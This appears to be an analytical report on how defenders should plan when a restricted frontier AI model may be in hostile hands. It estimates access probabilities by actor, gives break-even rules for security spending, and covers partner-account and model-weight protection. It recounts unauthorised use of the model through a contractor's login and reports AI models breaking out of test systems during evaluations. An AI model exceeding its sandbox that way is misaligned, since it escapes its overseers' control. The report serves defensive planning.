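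A multiplier between 1.5 and 3 seems reasonable for the Semafor report, and 10 would be far too high. The source described what officials suspected, so the claim can be false even if the source was honest and well informed. The White House had just issued a very unpopular order, and a story about Chinese spies made the order look better. The article also lacks the details that usually make a leak convincing. In its favour, an experienced reporter thought the source was in a position to know.

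A planner should apply the multiplier once, however many outlets carry the story. Nolan attributes the claim to "unnamed sources", in the plural. Semafor cited a second unnamed person, but only about Amazon's role. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reports that the government acted after suspicions arose about Mythos 5, but names no source for those suspicions in that passage. A reader who doubled the odds for each of four such reports would arrive at 74% instead of 26%, even though all four relied on the same person.

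The accounts of stolen weights that insiders gave Gladstone AI need similar treatment. They are more credible because they came from several people, some of whom may have worked close enough to the systems to know. But one researcher described only a running joke in the lab that China was "probably" spying on everything, which any outsider could suspect. Colleagues can also repeat the same rumour, so their accounts may not be independent. The accounts also stop in early 2024, and Harris and Harris write that most labs have improved their security somewhat since then. They are therefore better evidence about models that are now obsolete than about Mythos.

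Retelling can also make a claim stronger, as probably happened with Senator Warner's remark about Mythos and classified systems. When a dramatic statement has passed through two or three people, the safest version to use is the most modest one that any of them could have meant.

### Estimates by actor and form of access

The ranges below are judgements, not calculations from a data set, and a sensible reader could move most of them by half. Each range estimates the chance that at least one group of the given kind had the given type of access at some time between 7 April and early December 2026. For closed models, "access" means access without the developer's permission. The estimates exclude ordinary accounts because their use by all five kinds of actor is already documented.

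| Actor | Use of a restricted model | Possession of a 2026 frontier model's closed weights | A model about equal to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's intelligence services | 30–60% | 5–20% | 90–97% |
| Russia's intelligence services | 10–35% | 2–10% | 85–95% |
| Less powerful states | 5–15% | Under 3% | 75–95% |
| Organised crime | 5–15% | Under 1% | 70–90% |
| Small groups and individuals | 90–97% | Under 1% | 60–90% |

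The estimated probability of Chinese use of a restricted model starts at 35%, because hobbyists gained access on the first day and obtaining a partner's login is a modest goal for China's hackers. The absence of any firm sign of access lowers the estimate to 28%, assuming a Chinese service would go undetected 70% of the time. Doubling the odds to account for Semafor's source raises it to about 43%, near the middle of the range.

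The starting estimate for possession is lower because a thief has to do much more. Suppose there is a one in three chance that China made a top-priority attempt on at least one leading developer in this period, and a 40% chance that such an attempt succeeded. The chance of a successful theft is then 13%. No such theft has been reported, which lowers the estimate to about 11% if a theft would stay secret 80% of the time. Someone who is sure that China made the attempt, and keeps the same chance of success, would start at 40% and end at about 35%. It seems more likely than not that Chinese spies have got into a developer's network in some lesser way, for example by reading its internal messages.

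Russia's services are good at stealing logins and have used Claude heavily, but Russia has fewer chips and no AI company that could make much use of stolen weights. North Korea and Iran have fewer resources of every kind, though North Korea's thieves are persistent. The main evidence against organised crime having access is that one capable group tried hard to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed, and that gangs are bad at keeping secrets.

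The high figure for small groups comes almost entirely from the Discord channel that used Mythos Preview in April. A spy with the same access would not have told a journalist, and the table would not include the case. The figures therefore don't show that lone hackers are better at gaining access than the Chinese state.

The last column depends mostly on whether Kimi K3.1 Pro is as good as Mythos Preview, especially at browser exploits. The figures for gangs and individuals are lower because Kimi costs money to run and takes skill to use well.

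These are the chances that at least one attacker in a class has access, and the chance for any particular attacker is much smaller. If there is a 10% chance that exactly one of a hundred serious ransomware gangs has a restricted model, the chance that the gang attacking a particular hospital has it is about one in a thousand. The chance is higher if the model lets a gang attack many more victims than its rivals do. The gang is far more likely to be using a model that anyone can download.

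## Planning defences when access is uncertain

The hospital in that example still has to write a security plan, and a one-in-a-thousand chance is hard to include in one. A security plan starts from a threat model, which describes the attackers a defender expects, what they can do and what they want. It is often a plain list with no probabilities, and it rests on an unwritten assumption that ordinary criminals can't find new flaws in well-maintained software. That assumption was reasonable before AI models could write working exploits.

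The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence agency that also advises the country on cybersecurity, rejected a similar assumption on 30 April, three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. ASD (2026) wrote that it was "no longer safe" to assume that hostile actors lag the frontier by many months. This was premature for browser exploits, which the best open-weight models still couldn't write in July. But a lag in open models doesn't stop attackers from using a partner's login to reach a frontier model, as the Discord group did on the first day.

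### From one assumption to a table

A planner can list combinations of actor, form of access and date, and assign a probability to each, instead of assuming that "our attackers lack this model". The table below covers the combinations that matter most at the end of 2026. Its entries are judgements based on the tests and cases described earlier.

| Attacker and access | Plausible from | Speed of attack | Number of targets | Skill required | Value of obscurity |
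|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gang with no model near Mythos's level | Always | Days or weeks after a fix comes out | Many weak ones | High for anything new | Moderate |
| Gang with Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Hours or days | Hundreds of weak ones, some stronger ones | A few competent engineers | Low for common software |
| Small group on a hijacked Mythos account | April 2026 | Overnight | A few, since heavy use may attract attention | Low for the exploit, higher for staying hidden | Low for common software |
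| Intelligence service on a hijacked Mythos account | April 2026 | Overnight | A chosen few | The service already has it | Very low |
| Intelligence service with stolen weights | Any time since the model existed | Hours or days | Thousands, if it has the chips | Engineers to run the model | Very low |

An attacker's speed determines how long an organisation has to install a fix after the software's maker publishes it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the fix repaired, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned in April that frontier models could reportedly cut the time needed to find and exploit a flaw from months to hours.

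The number of targets an attacker can pursue matters most to organisations that were previously not worth attacking. Skilled hackers' time was expensive, so attackers spent it on banks rather than dental clinics. If an attempt costs a few dozen or a few hundred dollars in computing, clinics are worth attacking too. An attacker using a hijacked account can pursue fewer targets than one running a downloaded model, because the account's traffic has to keep looking normal.

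When attacks require less skill, defenders have to plan for more kinds of attackers. Mythos makes a foreign intelligence service faster, but such a service could already write exploits. A hospital that left dismissed employees with a grudge out of its plans because they lacked that skill now has to include them.

Obscurity is a defence that relies on attackers not knowing how a system works, and England's health service has turned to it. Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* reports that NHS England told staff to make all source code, which anyone could previously read and reuse, private by default from 11 May 2026. The blog post *NHS goes to war against open source* (2026) objects that others have already copied the code, that AI tools can analyse compiled programs and probe websites without it, and that closing thousands of repositories will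 take a great deal of work.

The first objection is strong for code published before May but weak for code written since. The second is only partly right. An attacker can take apart a program that runs on a user's machine, but the code behind a website stays on the server, and an outsider can only send requests and watch the replies. Hiding new server code therefore still slows an attacker who has Mythos, though it also shuts out volunteers who would have reported flaws. It doesn't slow an attacker who has already broken in and can read the code.

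The dates need as much attention as the probabilities, because hijacked accounts get closed and newer models overtake stolen and downloaded ones. A threat model with these rows therefore needs its next review scheduled less than a year away.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a security measure costs C. It prevents a loss of R if an attacker with access to the model goes after the organisation, and does nothing otherwise. If the chance of such an attack is p, the measure saves p × R on average. It is worth buying when

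p × R > C, or p > C ÷ R.

A measure that costs 2 million and prevents a loss of 20 million breaks even when the chance of that loss is 10% (2 ÷ 20). A planner who doesn't know whether the attacker has the model can still decide by estimating that chance, and should buy the measure at 15% but not at 5%.

Most mistakes come from the values people put into the formula. The chance of an attack on this organisation, p, is the chance that the attacker has access multiplied by the chance that an attacker with access would attack this organisation. A headline about Chinese spies with Mythos raises the first chance for a hospital in Ohio but hardly changes the second. R is only the part of the loss that the measure would prevent, and if two measures would prevent the same loss, it should be counted only once. C has to include staff time and disruption as well as the invoice, and all the figures must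 cover the same period.

The rule also compares averages, which suits an organisation that can absorb a bad year. If a single attack would bankrupt an organisation, it should buy protection at a lower probability than the rule requires, as people do when they insure a house. If the budget can't cover every measure that passes the test, the planner should start with those that save the most relative to their cost.

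### A hospital, a bank and a defence ministry

All three are considering the same measure, a round-the-clock team that looks for intruders who got in through unknown flaws. It costs 2 million a year. The chances of access follow the estimates in the previous section, and the other figures are invented.

| | Hospital | Large bank | Defence ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant attacker | Ransomware gang | North Korean thieves | Chinese intelligence |
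| Chance that it has a restricted model | 0.1% | 5% | 45% |
| Chance that it attacks this organisation within a year | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of both (p) | 0.02% | 1% | 36% |
| Loss the team would prevent (R) | 20 million | 400 million | Hard to price |
| Break-even chance (C ÷ R) | 10% | 0.5% | Unknown |

The team would save the hospital an average of 4,000 a year in losses but cost 2 million. Even if the true chance were a hundred times higher, at 2%, it would be far below the 10% needed to justify that cost, so the hospital can safely leave Mythos out of this decision.

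The bank should pay for the team, but only by a narrow margin. The team saves 4 million a year on average, but if both chances were half as large, it would save only 1 million. A loss of hundreds of millions is plausible. In 2016, hackers whom American prosecutors later linked to North Korea tried to take almost $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank and stole $81 million.

The ministry can't put a price on its war plans, but it can use the rule to calculate how large a loss would justify the team. At a 36% chance, the team pays for itself if it prevents a loss of more than 2 ÷ 0.36, or about 5.6 million. With China's access at 30%, the bottom of the range, the threshold rises to 8.3 million. Almost any set of military secrets is worth more than that, so the ministry should plan as if at least one of its attackers has the model.

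All three can accept the same facts and still plan on different assumptions, because they face different attackers and have different things to lose.

The hospital's answer depends on which models gangs use. Suppose that by the middle of 2027 half the gangs that attack hospitals use a downloaded model that can find unknown flaws. The chance of such an attack would then be 20% × 50%, or 10%, which is the break-even point. A hospital planner should therefore watch the open-weight models, and can mostly ignore rumours about who has broken into Anthropic.

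In an open letter, Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, told the firms it licenses to treat cyber resilience as a core condition of their licences, and warned that a weakness once considered isolated could affect the whole financial system, according to Digital Watch's *Australia’s ASIC urges cyber resilience as frontier AI raises risk*. A bank's own R leaves out what its failure would cost other banks, so a regulator has good reason to demand more protection than the bank would choose to buy. The hospital's 20 million likewise leaves out patients who die because an ambulance had to go elsewhere. A hospital board should either put a figure on those deaths or consider them separately.

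### Planning by date

A restricted model that is safe today may not be in six months. If the chance of a leak is 3% a month, the chance of at least one leak within m months is 1 − 0.97^m. That is about 17% after six months, 31% after twelve and 50% after nearly two years. Planners who consider only leaks may overestimate how much time they have, because an equivalent that anyone can download may come much sooner, as one did about seven months after Mythos Preview.

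The deadline for a repair is therefore the date when the chance of a leak passes the repair's break-even point or the date when an equivalent model should arrive, whichever is earlier. The next table uses a 3% monthly chance of a leak and a seven-month lag. It also assumes, pessimistically, that whoever benefits from a leak will attack the organisation.

| Break-even chance of the repair | Leak chance passes it after | Equivalent expected after | Deadline |
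|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 months | 7 months | 1.7 months |
| 10% | 3.5 months | 7 months | 3.5 months |
| 25% | 9.4 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| 50% | 22.8 months | 7 months | 7 months |

The deadline for cheap repairs that prevent large losses depends on leaks, while the deadline for all other repairs depends on equivalent models. For a restricted model released on 1 December 2026, a repair with a 10% break-even point would be due by mid-March 2027, and one with a 25% break-even point by the start of July.

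These are dates for finishing the work. If a hospital needs five months to replace the software that lets its suppliers log in remotely, and the deadline is seven months away, it has two months to choose a replacement and sign a contract. Replacing an old patient-records system might take eighteen months, which is longer than either deadline. A hospital that waits for a particular model to come out before starting such a project will finish too late, so it has to plan for models that don't exist yet.

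The next gap could be shorter or longer than seven months, so a sensible planner bases the deadline on the lag estimated from the latest tests and revises it when somebody publishes a strong open-weight model.

### Measures that pay whoever has the model

The simple rule assumed that a measure is useless against ordinary attackers. Few are. Let R₁ be what a measure saves on average if an attacker with the restricted model attacks, and R₀ what it saves if none does. The measure is then worth buying when

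p > (C − R₀) ÷ (R₁ − R₀).

If R₀ is at least as large as C, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and the planner should buy the measure whatever the value of p. Suppose a hospital spends 1 million a year on backups that an intruder can't delete. If ordinary ransomware has a 10% chance each year of causing a loss of 15 million that the backups would prevent, they save 1.5 million a year on average, without counting any attacks that use frontier models.

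Smaller, everyday savings also lower the break-even point. A measure that costs 1 million and would prevent 20 million in losses to an attacker with the restricted model has a break-even point of 5% if it has no other benefit. If it also prevents 800,000 a year in losses to ordinary attackers, the break-even point falls to about 1%.

Faster patching belongs in the first group for most organisations because they now patch so slowly. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites Verizon figures showing that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on that list in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and took a median of 43 days to fix one fully.

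The value of faster patching still depends on the attacker's speed. Suppose a slow attacker needs 30 days to turn a published fix into an attack and a fast one needs one day. The organisation is exposed from the day the attack is ready until the day it installs the fix.

| Time to install the fix | Days exposed to the slow attacker | Days exposed to the fast attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 13 | 42 |
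| 14 days | 0 | 13 |
| 3 days | 0 | 2 |

Cutting patching time from 43 days to 14 helps against both fast and slow attackers. Cutting it from 14 days to 3 helps only against fast ones, so an organisation should pay for that only if it expects a fast attacker. Most organisations with systems on the internet probably should pay for it, because GLM-5.3 turned Mozilla's fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

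Separating a network divides it so that someone who takes over one part, such as the computers at reception, can't easily reach the others. This limits an ordinary intruder with a stolen password as much as one with a zero-day. ASD considers it effective against AI as well, because in AISI's early tests Mythos Preview often got stuck where office computers were separated from industrial equipment. But the model got stuck before separation could have stopped it, and a newer version got through, so that evidence is weaker than it looks. Separation still makes an intruder take more steps, and in a real network each step gives the defenders another chance to notice.

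Planning for recovery helps regardless of how the attacker got in, at least for organisations that mainly need to keep working. A hospital that can rebuild its systems in two days has much less to fear from a gang, whatever model the gang uses. The ministry gains less, because restoring a server doesn't take back the documents a spy has copied from it.

Other measures are worthwhile only if attackers already have access or soon will. For the hospital, the round-the-clock team is one of these. Others are rewriting a working program because a better model might find flaws in it, and disconnecting a system that staff use online every day. A bank might also pay an outside firm to search its in-house software with the strongest model available. The planner should apply the break-even rule to each measure and list those that fail, with the probability of access at which each would pass. When the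 next strong model comes out, the hospital then only has to update its estimate of that probability and check it against the list.

### Assuming that the enemy knows the system

Military cryptographers faced a similar problem because they could not tell what the enemy had captured. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out requirements for military field ciphers. One was that the system must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key had to stay secret, because an army could change a key in a day but would need months to replace a cipher machine or retrain its clerks.

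Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, made the same assumption in his 1949 paper on secrecy systems: "the enemy knows the system". He called it pessimistic and therefore safe, but also realistic in the long run, because one has to expect the enemy to find out eventually. Planners who make this assumption can prepare for adversaries to gain access without estimating when they will.

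A hospital or bank should therefore assume that attackers know which products and versions it runs, who supplies them and roughly how its network is laid out. The only secrets its security depends on should be passwords, keys and other things it can replace quickly. It should also assume that attackers have access to well-known detection tools, since they can buy them too. The Russian-linked group in Anthropic's collection, for example, had AI agents test malware against security products.

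Kerckhoffs and Shannon are less help in judging an attacker's ability, because an attacker who knows how a system works may still be unable to break it. Modern cryptographers do put a limit on the attacker. They choose a key long enough that trying every possibility would take more computing than anyone could have. Each extra binary digit in the key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the user, so cryptographers can easily plan for a very strong attacker. To double the work of an attacker with Mythos, a hospital may have to replace equipment, retrain staff and close services for a weekend. It therefore needs the break-even rule, which cryptographers can mostly do without.

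A newer principle is to assume that the attacker is already inside. In 2010 Debora Plunkett, who then ran the NSA's defensive arm, said that the agency had to build its systems assuming that adversaries would get in. Defenders who follow this principle ask what an intruder could reach from each machine, how soon anyone would notice, and how to remove the intruder. These questions apply whether the intruder used Mythos, a downloaded model or a stolen password, so the principle is useful when nobody knows which models attackers have.

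Inner defences don't remove all the uncertainty. A model that can get through the outer defences may get through the inner ones too, in which case they only delay the attack. The team monitoring the network also has to act quickly. ASD (2026), in its questions for company boards published in August with the Australian Institute of Company Directors, asks whether an organisation could still detect and respond to attacks that took hours instead of days. Many response plans would fail that test because the person who can approve a shutdown is unavailable overnight.

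### What the Five Eyes agencies advised

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the six agencies that lead on cybersecurity in the Five Eyes countries published a joint statement to business leaders, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). The NSA and CISA signed for the United States. The statement's best-known line is that the change will take months, not years. It lists five actions:

1. Connect fewer systems to the internet and to each other, and isolate those that don't need the connection.
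2. Install security fixes faster, especially on operational systems with long update cycles.
3. Deal with old systems whose makers no longer support them.
4. Limit who can get into critical systems, and check their identity properly.
5. Test plans for responding to an attack, on the assumption that breaches will occur.

The agencies admit that none of this advice is new. They don't say whether any hostile government has a frontier model, and the advice doesn't depend on it. All five actions have a large R₀, so they would be worthwhile for most organisations even if no attacker ever gained access to Mythos. Some of the signatories presumably know more than the public about foreign access, but a planner can't infer what they know from this list, because they could have written it whether or not hostile governments had access.

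Singapore's agency had reasoned the same way in April. Digital Watch's *Singapore advisory warns frontier AI could accelerate cybersecurity risks* reports that the agency saw no sign of anyone misusing the new abilities but still advised organisations to strengthen their defences.

The June statement is least useful for choosing between the five. It gives no costs or order, so a hospital that can afford only two this year learns little from it. ASD's August guidance is better because it sets an order. Reducing exposure and fixing flaws come first, followed by old systems, access controls and preparation for incidents. Using AI for defence comes later, as a medium-term priority. The June statement urges organisations to use AI in their defences now, but ASD signed that statement too, so the difference is probably one of emphasis. A hospital with a 43-day backlog of fixes should follow the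 August order, because a tool that finds more flaws will only lengthen its queue.

The agencies also warn that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months, and this applies to their own advice too. This short lifespan is the best reason to put dates in a threat model.

### The case against assuming the worst

The first objection to planning as if every attacker has Mythos, because nobody can rule it out, is the cost. The hospital that hired the 2-million team to stop gangs with Mythos would have spent the money to prevent 4,000 in expected losses, when it could have bought two years of protected backups instead. Supporters of worst-case planning can fairly reply that the estimates may be badly wrong. But the hospital's expected losses would have to be 500 times the estimate to justify the team, and an organisation that ignores estimates because they might be that far off has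 no basis for refusing any purchase.

#### Alarm fatigue

People who hear an alarm all day stop reacting to it. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed software flaws in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). A team that treated every flaw as an emergency would respond to about 72 flaws with no known exploitation for every one known to have been exploited. Disclosures are also growing faster than attacks. *The patch tsunami is here, and it’s not someone else’s problem* (Selden, 2026) cites Google figures showing that monthly disclosures doubled between January and July, while the number of flaws under active attack rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. Google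 evidently counts exploitation much more narrowly than Bressers does, but both sets of figures suggest that most flaws can wait.

Defenders can sort software flaws by urgency, as CISA (2026) told US federal agencies to do in a directive issued on 10 June. Agencies sort each flaw by four questions: whether the system is exposed to the public, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it would give them control of the system. If all four answers are yes, the agency has three days to install the fix and must also check whether anyone broke in before then. At one large agency CISA studied, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait until the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, wrote on LinkedIn that he expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more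 than a hundred agencies can meet them. Agencies have to meet the new timelines by 7 December, so there will soon be evidence on both points.

The legal briefing *CISA directive highlights risk based vulnerability management* points out that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers exploit before CISA has listed them, or flaws that have no fix yet. An intelligence service using Mythos in secret would exploit those flaws. Patching in the right order protects a hospital from gangs, but the ministry also needs to separate its systems and have people watching the network.

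#### Hurried patches

Installing security fixes can also cause outages. On 17 November an internal network that the NSA uses for classified information went down. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Fox News that the cause was patching after an October alert about flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many of the world's websites. AI had helped to find the flaws. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), quotes Clayton as saying that some systems did "not come back up" as expected. The NSA said only that the network went offline during scheduled routine maintenance. The two accounts are compatible, since agencies install fixes during maintenance, but only Clayton attributed the outage to rushed patching.

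Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration had failures within the same week. The government sees no sign of a link between them, and Microsoft traced its outage to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, so hurried AI-era patching can't have caused all of them. But such patching will probably cause more failures. Yuval Itzchakov, of the security company A Security, told Reuters that emergency fixes now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. *Trump Spy Chief Gives Chilling Warning About More Outages* (Francis, 2026) reports that Clayton also expects further "glitches, gaps, interruptions in service".

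A version of the break-even rule tells a planner when to hurry. Installing a fix at once is better than testing it first if

Installing a fix before testing it has a lower expected loss than waiting when the chance of an attack through the flaw during testing, multiplied by the loss from the attack, is greater than the extra chance that the untested fix fails, multiplied by the loss from the failure.

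If skipping the tests adds a 2% chance of an outage that would cost a hospital 1 million, skipping them costs 20,000 on average. If a successful attack would cost 20 million, the hospital should skip the tests when the chance of a successful attack during testing is above 0.1%. The chance could easily be that high for a flaw in its public website that gangs are already exploiting, but it usually won't be for a flaw in a program that only the accounts department can reach.

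The answer reverses for equipment that keeps patients alive. If a failed fix could cause 50 million in harm, the break-even chance rises to 5%, and the hospital should disconnect the machine or put it behind another barrier while it tests the fix. Britain's NCSC similarly advises organisations to "update by default", with exceptions for safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. An organisation can also install a fix on a few machines first and keep a way to undo it, which lowers the chance of a total failure and takes only a few hours.

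#### Withdrawing the tools from defenders

Fear of hostile access can also lead a government or developer to withdraw a model from the people who use it for defence, as happened for two weeks or more in June. Defenders then lose a tool that helps them find flaws to fix. According to ASD, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found in a single release of Firefox.

Withdrawing a model from every partner stops a spy who is using a partner's account, but if the spy has a stolen copy or an equivalent model, only the defenders lose access. A government that suspects an intruder in one partner's account should therefore close that account first. Withdrawing the model from everyone makes sense only if the intruder could be in many accounts and nobody can tell which.

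Defenders can also make themselves less dependent on any one model. In the middle of the year, ASD (2026) described "harnesses", which are programs that make one or more models plan a search, check each other's results and try again. It wrote that mid-range models with a good harness can achieve results comparable to those of the best models. Companies that sell such models and harnesses, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, helped with that advice. The claim can't hold for every task, since Kimi K3 failed at full browser exploits in July, but it is plausible for searching a hospital's own software for common mistakes. Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* reports that Australia's government has likewise told its departments that they don't need the most advanced models to stay protected.

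With a harness, a hospital can keep searching its software for flaws even if a government order or a company's decision cuts off its access to the best model, though it still needs somebody who can fix them. Attackers can build harnesses too, so this does not give defenders a lead.

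## Reducing leaks and finding them sooner

Hospitals and banks can prepare for an attacker who has a frontier model, but they can't stop the attacker from getting one. Developers, their partners and governments have more influence over that. The cheapest improvement is securing partners' accounts better. The only publicly known leak of Mythos came through a contractor's login.

### Partners' and contractors' accounts

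In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), Jeff Brown, an adviser at the security research firm, partly blamed that leak on "shared credentials". Anthropic has not confirmed this. There are well-known remedies for shared credentials, and OpenAI uses several of them in Daybreak, a programme that gives vetted security professionals models that refuse fewer hacking requests.

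Individual applicants to Daybreak have to prove who they are. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a check of a government identity document and of signals such as the health of the applicant's device. This stops people from signing up under invented names, but it doesn't stop someone who works for an intelligence service and applies under their real name, or a spy with a good stolen identity. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Priorities* that North Korean operatives have used stolen identities and AI-generated images to get American IT jobs. Errors in the checks also affect honest users. OpenAI found a fault in its verification process, withdrew access from the affected accounts and told their owners to apply again.

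OpenAI says existing individual members also had to register a hardware security key by 1 October. When a member logs in, the website sends a random number, the key signs it with a secret that never leaves the device, and the website checks the signature. A stolen password is then not enough to log in, and nobody can share the login by pasting it into a chat. Each member needs a device, and some will get locked out, possibly for good if they lose every key and recovery code. Hardware keys don't stop malware on a computer where the member has already logged in, or prevent the member from letting a friend use that computer.

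The rule is weaker for organisations, including those where contractors work. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* lets an organisation state that its own login system resists phishing instead of enrolling each person, so OpenAI has to trust that statement. OpenAI also requires organisations using its GPT-6 Cyber model to connect from an approved network address. A similar rule at Anthropic's contractor would probably have stopped Discord members from using Mythos at home, unless their insider could route the traffic through the contractor's network. It would not stop an intruder who was already inside that network.

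OpenAI also issues a separate key for each project, so a stolen key exposes only one project, and the logs show where the key came from. But this gives partners more keys to manage, and they may forget to cancel some.

A contractor who grades a model's answers needs access only while grading, so the developer can let that access expire after each job. This adds paperwork and some delays, and it doesn't help with evaluators who need long, unrestricted sessions to measure hacking ability. Software can also remove access quickly with little effort. For example, OpenAI withdraws an individual's access if the account no longer has a qualifying key. But only the partner knows when one of its employees has left, so the developer's login system has to depend on the partner's staff records.

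Logs are useful only if somebody searches them. Anthropic's models broke into systems four times during tests, and the company found three of those break-ins when it searched its records in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports six affected runs out of 141,006. Someone who read 500 of those runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing an affected one. Searching for intruders involves the same problem of scale, so developers need software that searches every record.

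### How many partners, and for how long

By the start of June, the first fifty or so Glasswing partners had found about 200 serious flaws each, on average. Anthropic wrote at the time that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools. Giving them all access would make a leak practically certain, as the earlier formula for many partners shows.

Suppose a partner's repairs prevent losses of B a month, the partner has a chance q of leaking each month, and a leak would cause losses of L. Admitting the partner is worthwhile when

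B > q × L.

If q is 0.5% and L is 1 billion, the repairs have to prevent losses of at least 5 million a month. A company whose software runs water systems in several countries could prevent that much, but a consultancy that wants to try the model probably couldn't.

L shrinks with time because a later leak gives attackers a shorter lead before an equivalent open-weight model comes out. The table below assumes that an equivalent comes out after seven months and that each partner has a 0.5% chance of leaking the model each month. It shows the expected number of months that intruders have the model before the equivalent comes out, summed over all leaks.

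| Restricted release | Nobody finds the leaks | Developer closes each leak after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 partners throughout | 6.1 | 0.8 |
| 50 partners for two months, then 200 | 15.5 | 2.6 |
| 200 partners throughout | 24.5 | 3.4 |

Anthropic's release roughly followed the middle row. Compared with admitting all 200 partners at once, it cuts the intruders' time by 37% if nobody finds the leaks, and the partners' time by only 21%. But finding leaks quickly matters more than keeping the list short. Intruders get less time with 200 partners and leaks that last two weeks than with 50 partners and leaks that nobody finds. In practice, a developer will find some leaks and miss others.

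Once an equivalent is public, restricting a model for longer protects little and still keeps the model from defenders outside the programme. The US government has also created a "trusted partner" programme for early access to new models. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes companies' uncertainty about it. A developer that doesn't choose its own partners can't easily apply a test like the one above.

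### Protecting the weights

Every copy of the weights needs guarding, so the simplest measure is to keep fewer. A talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Security*, mentions that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops. Training also produces copies, because developers regularly save checkpoints, snapshots of the model that let them restart after a failure. A 90-day run that saves one every six hours produces 360. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that existing standards don't adequately cover access to these copies. The main drawback of deleting old checkpoints is that developers can no longer go back to them, but at least one copy has to remain wherever the model runs.

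Limiting outgoing data makes the remaining copies harder to steal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts the requirements a developer would have to meet for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, and proposes a strict limit. The weights would stay in "weight enclaves", groups of machines in a single building that run only approved code, and hardware would cap the data leaving them. Larger amounts of data would have to leave on an encrypted disk. The cap would still work if a thief got past every alarm.

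Limiting data transfers mainly burdens companies that train one model in several places, because the sites have to exchange updates constantly. For a model the size of Kimi K3, one full exchange at two bytes per parameter is 5.6 terabytes, which would take 560 days at 10 gigabytes a day. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that companies could carry updates between sites on disks once a day. Their network also has no outside connections, so it suits a model kept for internal research but not one that 200 partners use over the internet.

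Encryption protects weights in storage, but the chips have to decrypt them to run the model. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers are not yet practical for models of this size, according to a paper by Anthropic. "Confidential computing" therefore decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware. The machine first sends a signed statement of which software it is running, and the developer's server releases the decryption key only if that software is on its approved list. An administrator at a cloud provider such as Amazon, or an intruder with the administrator's password, could then control the machine but not read the weights.

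Current chips don't fully achieve this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for part of the protection, and manufacturers don't promise that the protection will withstand physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several approved operations to extract the weights. The protection also makes faults harder to diagnose, because engineers can't easily look inside a malfunctioning machine.

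Gekker and colleagues propose a "secure weight module" that would hold the weights and do all the calculation inside one tamper-resistant device, with a target slowdown of less than 10%. Security firms estimate that tamper resistance good enough to stop a leading state would take 18 months to four years to develop, and the whole device is probably several years from production. A rival could still train a model on the answers the device gives users.

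Hardware protections don't eliminate the risk from insiders. The draft standard requires two people to approve critical operations on the most sensitive models, and it calls for more thorough vetting of staff with greater access. A private employer can't investigate someone's finances and foreign contacts the way a government can, so Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting is enough.

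### How long the highest level would take

Published estimates for SL5 range from "today" to more than five years, largely because they describe different things.

| Goal | Estimate | From |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | About 1 year, with private money | Gekker and colleagues |
| SL4 | 2 to 3 years, with private money | Gekker and colleagues |
| SL5 | At least 5 years, with government help | Gekker and colleagues |
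| Being able to switch to SL5 within six months | 2028 or 2029 | Thiergart and colleagues |
| An SL5 centre that runs finished models but doesn't train them | Construction can start now | RAND |

The 2028 or 2029 date is the SL5 Task Force's own target for itself, while the five-year estimate is a forecast of 2031 at the earliest. The task force is the non-profit group behind the draft. Gekker works for Irregular, which sells security testing to developers and ran the environment in which all six of Anthropic's runs went wrong. Irregular would profit from a large security programme, though that gives it no obvious reason to exaggerate how long one would take.

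RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic because it covers an easier task. The proposed centres would run fixed software and use data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response, where customers might accept such limits, but a company that serves the public and updates its model every few weeks would not.

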